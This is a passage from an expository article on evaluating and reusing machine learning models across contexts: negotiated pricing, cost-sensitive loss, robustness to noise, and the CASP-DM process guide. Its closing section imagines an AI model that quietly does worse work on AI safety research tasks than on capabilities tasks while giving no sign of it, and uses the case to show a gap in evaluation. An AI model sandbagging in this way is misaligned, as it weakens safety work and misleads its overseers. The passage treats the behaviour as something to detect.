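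The prices also depend on how precisely the seller can predict a customer's limit. The third customer above has a predicted limit of €200,000 with a spread of €50,000, and the best single offer to them is about €155,000. The customer in the earlier flat example has the same predicted limit but a spread of €20,000, and would be asked for €168,000, about €13,000 more. People who share more information about themselves could therefore get worse offers, even if they are no richer or keener than anyone else.

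### What past sales reveal about a new price

The 2009 paper has no experiments with several customers or products. The team then published *Data Mining Strategies for CRM Negotiation Prescription Problems* (2010), where CRM stands for customer relationship management, and the 2011 article. In that article's experiments on retail pricing, strategies based on negotiable features earned higher profits. The work has had little visible influence. By April 2026, the academic database Scopus listed seven citations of the 2011 article.

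Higher profits in an experiment are hard to interpret because scoring a pricing strategy requires knowing how each customer would have responded to prices they were not offered. Sales records do not contain this information, so the experimenter has to assume or simulate it. If the experimenter makes an assumption similar to the model's, such as that each customer has a fixed limit on what they will pay, the test will favour the model.

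The main objection to the method rests on the same gap in the records. A model fitted to past sales learns which prices went with which outcomes, but the seller needs to know what a different price would cause. The two can differ widely when sellers had a reason for setting past prices as they did. Bella and colleagues themselves note that sellers often give discounts to customers who are less eager to buy, which is enough to create the problem.

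An agent might always ask keen customers for €200,000 and reluctant customers for €180,000 for the same kind of flat. If 80% of the keen customers and 40% of the reluctant ones bought, and the records don't show who was keen, a model will learn that people are twice as likely to buy at the higher price. It will estimate the expected profit at €160,000 for the higher price and €72,000 for the lower, so the agent will stop giving discounts. But if only 20% of reluctant customers would buy at €200,000, the expected profit from each of them will fall from €72,000 to €40,000.

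Recording who was keen would only partly help. Every keen customer in these records was asked for €200,000 and every reluctant one for €180,000, so the data contain no case of a reluctant customer at the higher price. Any prediction for that case would be an extrapolation based on the model's mathematical form.

Predicting the highest acceptable price avoids the most absurd result, because the curve P(p) always falls as the price rises, but the curve can still be in the wrong place. A completed sale shows only that the buyer's limit was at least the price paid, and a refusal shows only that the limit was below the price asked. If the agent trains the model on completed sales and treats the prices paid as limits, the model will underestimate what those buyers would have paid. The training data will also leave out the people who refused, whose limits were generally lower. The first error makes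 the estimates too low and the second makes them too high, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

The 2009 paper does not discuss cause and effect. Bella Sanjuán and colleagues cite the economist James Heckman's 1979 article on sample selection bias, the error that arises when the cases in a dataset are not a random sample of those that matter. They also cite work on conjoint analysis, in which market researchers ask people to choose between hypothetical products. These surveys are one way to learn about prices that nobody has charged, although people may choose differently when they spend their own money.

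Economists have long dealt with this problem, since a curve of purchases against price is a demand curve. The most reliable solution is to vary the price at random among similar customers, so that keenness can't explain the difference in sales. An online shop can do this in a few days at little cost, but an estate agent who handles 30 flats a year can't, and may have to look for past price changes unrelated to demand, such as those caused by a change in tax. Where neither is possible, the agent can adjust for every recorded reason behind past prices and hope that no important one is missing.

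The expected-profit calculation would work the same way with a curve obtained by any of these methods. A seller who has tested prices at random can reasonably use the methods of Bella and colleagues to turn the results into offers. A seller who has only ordinary sales records is safer making small changes around the usual prices than moving far to reach the top of a fitted curve, where the records may include few sales or none.

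## Testing a reused model and predicting how it will perform

Developers often sum up a model's quality in one number, such as the share of test cases it gets right. That number comes from one dataset, one decision threshold and one view of how bad each error is. It may be a poor guide to how the model will do at a clinic with different costs or for a seller with different prices.

### Loss across a range of contexts

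Hernández-Orallo and colleagues measure a model's loss separately in each context. They write it as Q(R, m, D, θ), the loss when someone applies model m to dataset D in context θ, using procedure R to adapt the model. A context plot is a graph of Q against θ. One model dominates another over a region of contexts if its loss is equal or lower at every point in that region. If the models' curves cross, neither dominates everywhere, and the better choice depends on the contexts in which the user will apply the model.

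The expected loss reduces the whole plot to one number:

L = ∫ Q(R, m, D, θ) w(θ) dθ,

where w(θ) is the weight of each context, meaning how likely the model is to meet it. With only a few possible contexts, the integral becomes a weighted sum.

*Reframing in context* illustrates this with four cases. A model gives them scores of 0.85, 0.65, 0.45 and 0.25, and only the first and third are really positive. The context is the cost proportion c, and the paper's results follow from the loss

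Q = 2 × [c × missed positives + (1 − c) × false alarms],

with misses and false alarms both counted as shares of all four cases. When c is 0.5, this is simply the share of wrong answers.

With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the model flags the first two cases. It misses one positive and raises one false alarm, so the loss is 2 × [c/4 + (1 − c)/4] = 0.5 whatever the costs are. The plot is therefore a flat line, and the expected loss is also 0.5.

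The user can instead set the threshold according to the costs and flag every case with a score above 1 − c, as the clinic did.

| Cost proportion c | Cases flagged | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.15 | None | c |
| 0.15 to 0.35 | The first | c/2 |
| 0.35 to 0.55 | The first two | 0.5 |
| 0.55 to 0.75 | The first three | (1 − c)/2 |
| Above 0.75 | All four | 1 − c |

If every value of c is equally likely, the moving threshold's expected loss is 0.2025. It dominates the fixed threshold because its loss is never above 0.5. But an ordinary accuracy test treats both errors as equally bad, so it measures performance only at c = 0.5, where the two thresholds tie. The test would show that the model is wrong half the time with either threshold, but not that the moving threshold has less than half the expected loss of the fixed one.

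The figure of 0.2025 is also the model's Brier score, a common measure of how good probabilities are. To calculate it, a developer counts each positive as 1 and each negative as 0, then averages the squared differences from the scores:

(0.15² + 0.65² + 0.55² + 0.25²) / 4 = 0.2025.

The two match because the loss on each case, added up over all contexts, is the squared error that the Brier score averages. The model misses a positive case with score s whenever c is below 1 − s, and adding up 2c over those contexts gives (1 − s)². It raises a false alarm on a negative case with score s whenever c is above 1 − s, and adding up 2(1 − c) over those contexts gives s². The Brier score is therefore the expected loss for a user who adjusts the threshold and considers all cost proportions equally likely.

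The lowest possible loss for these four scores is 0.125, which the user would reach by flagging only the first case when c is below 0.5 and the first three when it is above. In practice, nobody could choose those cutoffs without knowing the true classes. If the scores had been 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the ordinary moving threshold would also have reached 0.125. The gap between 0.2025 and 0.125 therefore comes from badly calibrated scores, and the remaining 0.125 comes from ranking a negative case above a positive one.

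All these averages depend on how the contexts are weighted. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge that any default choice can be controversial, and that researchers have long argued over whether to treat all cost proportions as equally likely. Suppose the four-case model will be used in only two contexts, c = 0.9, where its loss is 0.1, and c = 0.5, where its loss is 0.5. If 80% of its use is in the first context, the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18. If 80% is in the second, it is 0.42. Someone who assumed the first split when the second was correct would predict less than half the real loss, even if they knew the model's exact loss in each context.

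### Noisy data and difficult cases

When only the costs change, a developer can draw the whole context plot from one set of test predictions. Noise in the inputs is harder to handle because it changes the predictions themselves in ways that depend on the model, so the developer has to test the model at many noise levels and connect the results.

Ramírez-Quintana did such a study with Ferri, Hernández-Orallo and Martínez-Usó, and presented it at the 2014 workshop in Nancy. According to Ferri, Flach and Lachiche's (2015) *Report of the First International Workshop on Learning over Multiple Contexts*, the team compared several regression methods at different noise levels and argued that someone who knows the level can pick the best model for it. *Reframing in context* cites the study for cases where a sensor's measurement error depends on the temperature. A factory with such sensors could estimate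 the noise level from the temperature. Suppose one model's average error is 2 units with clean data but rises to 8 on the hottest days, while another's rises only from 3 to 5. A test on clean data would favour the first model, but the factory should switch to the second once it is hot enough for the second to have the lower error. The approach depends on knowing the noise level, and the temperature would not indicate that level if a sensor were failing for some other reason.

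In her later work, she studies which types of model cope best with noise, and on which cases. In *Family and Prejudice* (2020), Fabra-Boluda, Ferri, Ramírez-Quintana and colleagues grouped learning methods by how they behave instead of by how they work. They trained 65 models on each of 75 datasets and measured how often each pair agreed, especially on unusual inputs with little training data. Models that look equally good on ordinary cases can disagree sharply on such inputs. They sorted the methods into 18 families based on these comparisons.

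Fabra-Boluda, Ferri and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Testing of Machine Learning Families using Instance-level IRT-Difficulty*, took one model from each family and tested it on three datasets: printed letters, handwritten digits and a robot's sensor readings. They first estimated how difficult each case was with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It assumes that the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between a system's ability and the case's difficulty:

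P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty))),

where a sets how steeply the chance rises. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. With a = 1 and an ability two units above the difficulty, it is 88%. The team inferred the difficulties from up to 2,000 earlier sets of predictions for each dataset.

They then added random noise to the inputs, with a spread one-fifth of each input's normal variation, and compared every model's answers before and after. For most models, the harder a case was, the more likely its answer was to change. A few, such as naive Bayes, reacted more to the amount of noise than to the difficulty, and a few others barely changed. Unexpectedly, the noise also changed many of the answers that a rule-based model called JRip gave on easy cases. Among the easiest handwritten digits, JRip labelled 479 as a 6 before the noise and only 256 afterwards.

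The researchers compared the models' answers with their earlier answers rather than with the truth, because noise can turn one kind of case into another. Their measure therefore shows how stable a model's answers are, but stable answers can still be wrong. They call the study a proof of concept, and its three datasets are too few to rank types of model in general. The study's more useful suggestion is that a developer can estimate the difficulty of a new case from similar old ones, then let the model decide only the cases easy enough for it to be reliable.

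Ramírez-Quintana has continued this research in two 2024 papers, *Unveiling the robustness of machine learning families* (with Fabra-Boluda, Ferri and Martínez-Plumed) and *Noise Tolerance and Robustness Ranking in Machine Learning Models* (with Cristina Padró-Ferragut and Martínez-Plumed). VRAIN's page on its expertise in this area, *Robustness of AI models*, lists her as the scientific officer and recommends evaluating models under different operating conditions.

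### Planning a project around reuse

A developer can run these tests only if someone has thought about contexts early enough to collect the right data. CASP-DM, a project guide that Ramírez-Quintana co-wrote, is meant to ensure this. It extends CRISP-DM, a standard data mining process that engineers released in 1999 with European Union funding. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues keep CRISP-DM's six phases so that its many users can switch easily, and they add tasks to each phase.

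| Phase | Main work in CRISP-DM | What CASP-DM adds |
|---|---|---|
| Business understanding | Set the goals and plan the project | Decide whether the model must work in several contexts, and which changes to expect |
| Data understanding | Collect and explore the data | Collect data rich enough to represent those contexts |
| Data preparation | Select, clean and format the data | Choose the contexts that matter and a way to record them |
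| Modelling | Build and test models | Pair a versatile model with a reframing procedure, draw context plots, and revise the model if new data contradict it |
| Evaluation | Check the results against the goals | Check them in every relevant context |
| Deployment | Put the model to use and maintain it | Keep measuring the context, choose among stored models, and check that contexts stay within the expected range |

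The last addition matters most for prediction. If the contexts drift outside the range the team planned for, the team returns to an earlier phase of CASP-DM to evaluate the models again. At the end of the project, the team also records how much it reused models, what resources reframing and retraining each took, and whether the models were flexible enough.

The guide's running example is the MoReBikeS contest, where the context is the station and the time. The organisers had trained six simple models for each of the 200 old stations. One solution predicts the number of bikes at a new station by averaging the forecasts of the best model from each of the nearest old stations. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues report, without figures, that this did better than retraining. But the comparison favours reuse, because the old models had learned from more than two years of records at all 200 stations,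 while anyone who retrained had such records for only ten stations and a single month for the other 190. The result is good evidence that reused models help someone who cannot get the original data, but it does not show whether they would beat a new model trained on all of that data.

The example also gives little detail on the deployment phase. Its entry on planning deployment consists of two questions, including how often the company needs to retrain. The guide includes an instruction to watch for contexts outside the expected range, but no rule for how far outside is too far.

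*Ensuring the Robustness and Reliability of Data-Driven Knowledge Discovery Models in Production* (2020), a survey of data mining in manufacturing, lists CASP-DM as one of several extensions of CRISP-DM. Martínez-Plumed, Contreras-Ochando and colleagues, the same eight researchers who proposed CASP-DM, took a different direction in *CRISP-DM Twenty Years Later* (2019). They argue that CRISP-DM still suits projects with a clear goal, but that many projects now start with data that people suspect are valuable. They add six exploratory activities, such as looking for a goal or for new sources of data, and four for managing data, such as simulating or publishing them. They also drop the fixed order, so each project follows its own path, or trajectory, through the activities. For example, an insurer might go through all six standard phases to build customer profiles, realise that data on how people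 drive would improve them, install sensors in cars, and then return to preparing data and training models.

The researchers checked their list of activities against 51 real projects collected by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and it covered all of them. The paper has been much more influential than most of the work on reframing, with 275 Scopus citations in the University of Bristol's record. But it mentions CASP-DM only in a list of earlier extensions, and its map of activities contains the six original phases without the added tasks on context. A team that follows only this paper could easily skip those tasks. That would be a problem for the insurer, which has changed its customers' data and possibly their driving, and so needs context checks more than a project with a fixed goal does.

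### When a forecast of the loss will hold

Reusing a model unchanged makes it easier to predict how a deployed system will behave, because earlier tests of the model remain valid. The user only needs to work out how the new context affects the loss, whereas each retrained model needs new tests. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues add that repeated retraining risks overfitting to the context, that is, learning accidental features of one setting that will not last.

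A clinic using the classifier that catches 80% of ill patients and wrongly flags 20% of healthy ones expects 1,000 patients, of whom 200 will be ill. Before it sees any of them, it can forecast 40 misses and 160 false alarms. If a miss costs four times as much as a false alarm, the total cost is 4 × 40 + 160 = 320 units. The clinic can repeat the calculation for any share of ill patients and any costs, without new data or a new model.

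Now suppose the patients come in earlier, with milder symptoms, and the classifier catches only 60% of those who are ill. It will miss 80 of them, and the total cost will be 480, 50% more than forecast. The forecast is wrong because the clinic allowed for changes in cost and in the share of patients who are ill, but not in how ill those patients are. The model has not changed, and its original test was correct.

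A forecast is therefore reliable only if somebody foresaw the contexts, expressed them in parameters and weighted them correctly. *Reframing in context* partly acknowledges this, since its expected loss assumes that the user knows the context correctly, and it treats unexpected contexts as a limit on the method's scope. Unexpected contexts are a more serious problem for someone who relies on the forecast, because nothing in it shows that a parameter is missing. The only protection is to keep comparing predictions with real outcomes, which is slow when outcomes arrive late.

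Acting on predictions can cause a further failure, even if the team listed every context correctly at the start. In the bicycle data, operators leave some stations empty at night, knowing that riders will fill them during the day. A model trained on these records has learned the operators' habits along with the riders'. If the company starts moving bikes according to the model's forecasts, those habits will change and the old pattern will weaken. A correct warning may also look like a mistake. If the model predicts that a station will run out and a van brings ten bikes in time, the records will show bikes at a station that was forecast to have none. The same problem arises when a seller uses a model to set prices. The 2019 paper says that predicting the effects of an intervention requires a causal understanding of the data, and may require randomised experiments or simulations to produce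 new data.

### General-purpose AI

The papers on reframing and robustness deal mostly with models that have one task and a fixed form of answer. Applying their reasoning to general-purpose AI, such as chatbots and coding agents, is an inference that does not appear in the papers.

The approach seems to carry over well to narrow uses of large language models. A company that uses one to mark urgent emails can collect a few hundred of its own emails, decide how bad each error is and draw a context plot. The forecast should hold as long as the emails stay similar and the provider keeps the same model. If the provider replaces the model, the earlier tests are no longer valid, just as they wouldn't be after retraining.

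A general-purpose system used for open-ended work is much harder to cover, because its context includes everything in the instructions and in the files it reads, and nobody can list in advance which details will affect its work. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues thought that describing contexts by parameters suited non-interactive learning best and needed rethinking for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily to train AI agents.

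To see the difficulty, suppose an AI model completes 60% of a set of coding tasks when the instructions describe them as research on making AI more capable, but only 40% of matched tasks described as AI safety research. Suppose it also gives no sign that it is doing worse work on the safety tasks.

The framing of the task is what *Reframing in context* calls a context parameter, but evaluators would have little reason to include it, especially if earlier models had shown no gap between capabilities and safety research. Someone who tested the model only on capabilities research would forecast a completion rate of 60%. If they then used it equally for both, the actual rate would be 50%, and for safety research alone it would be 40%.

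Estimating the difficulty of each task would not catch this either, because the tasks are matched and a method based only on difficulty should give both versions the same forecast. Adding random noise to the inputs, as in the studies of model families, would also be unlikely to reveal a change that depends on what the task is for.

If evaluators discovered the effect, they could treat framing as one more parameter, measure the completion rate under each description and weight the two rates by how often they expect each description to be used. This would correct the forecast for this model and this difference in framing. They still would not know which other details matter, or whether the next model will react to the same ones. Evaluators can search for such details by changing one feature of a task at a time, but they can test only the features they think of.
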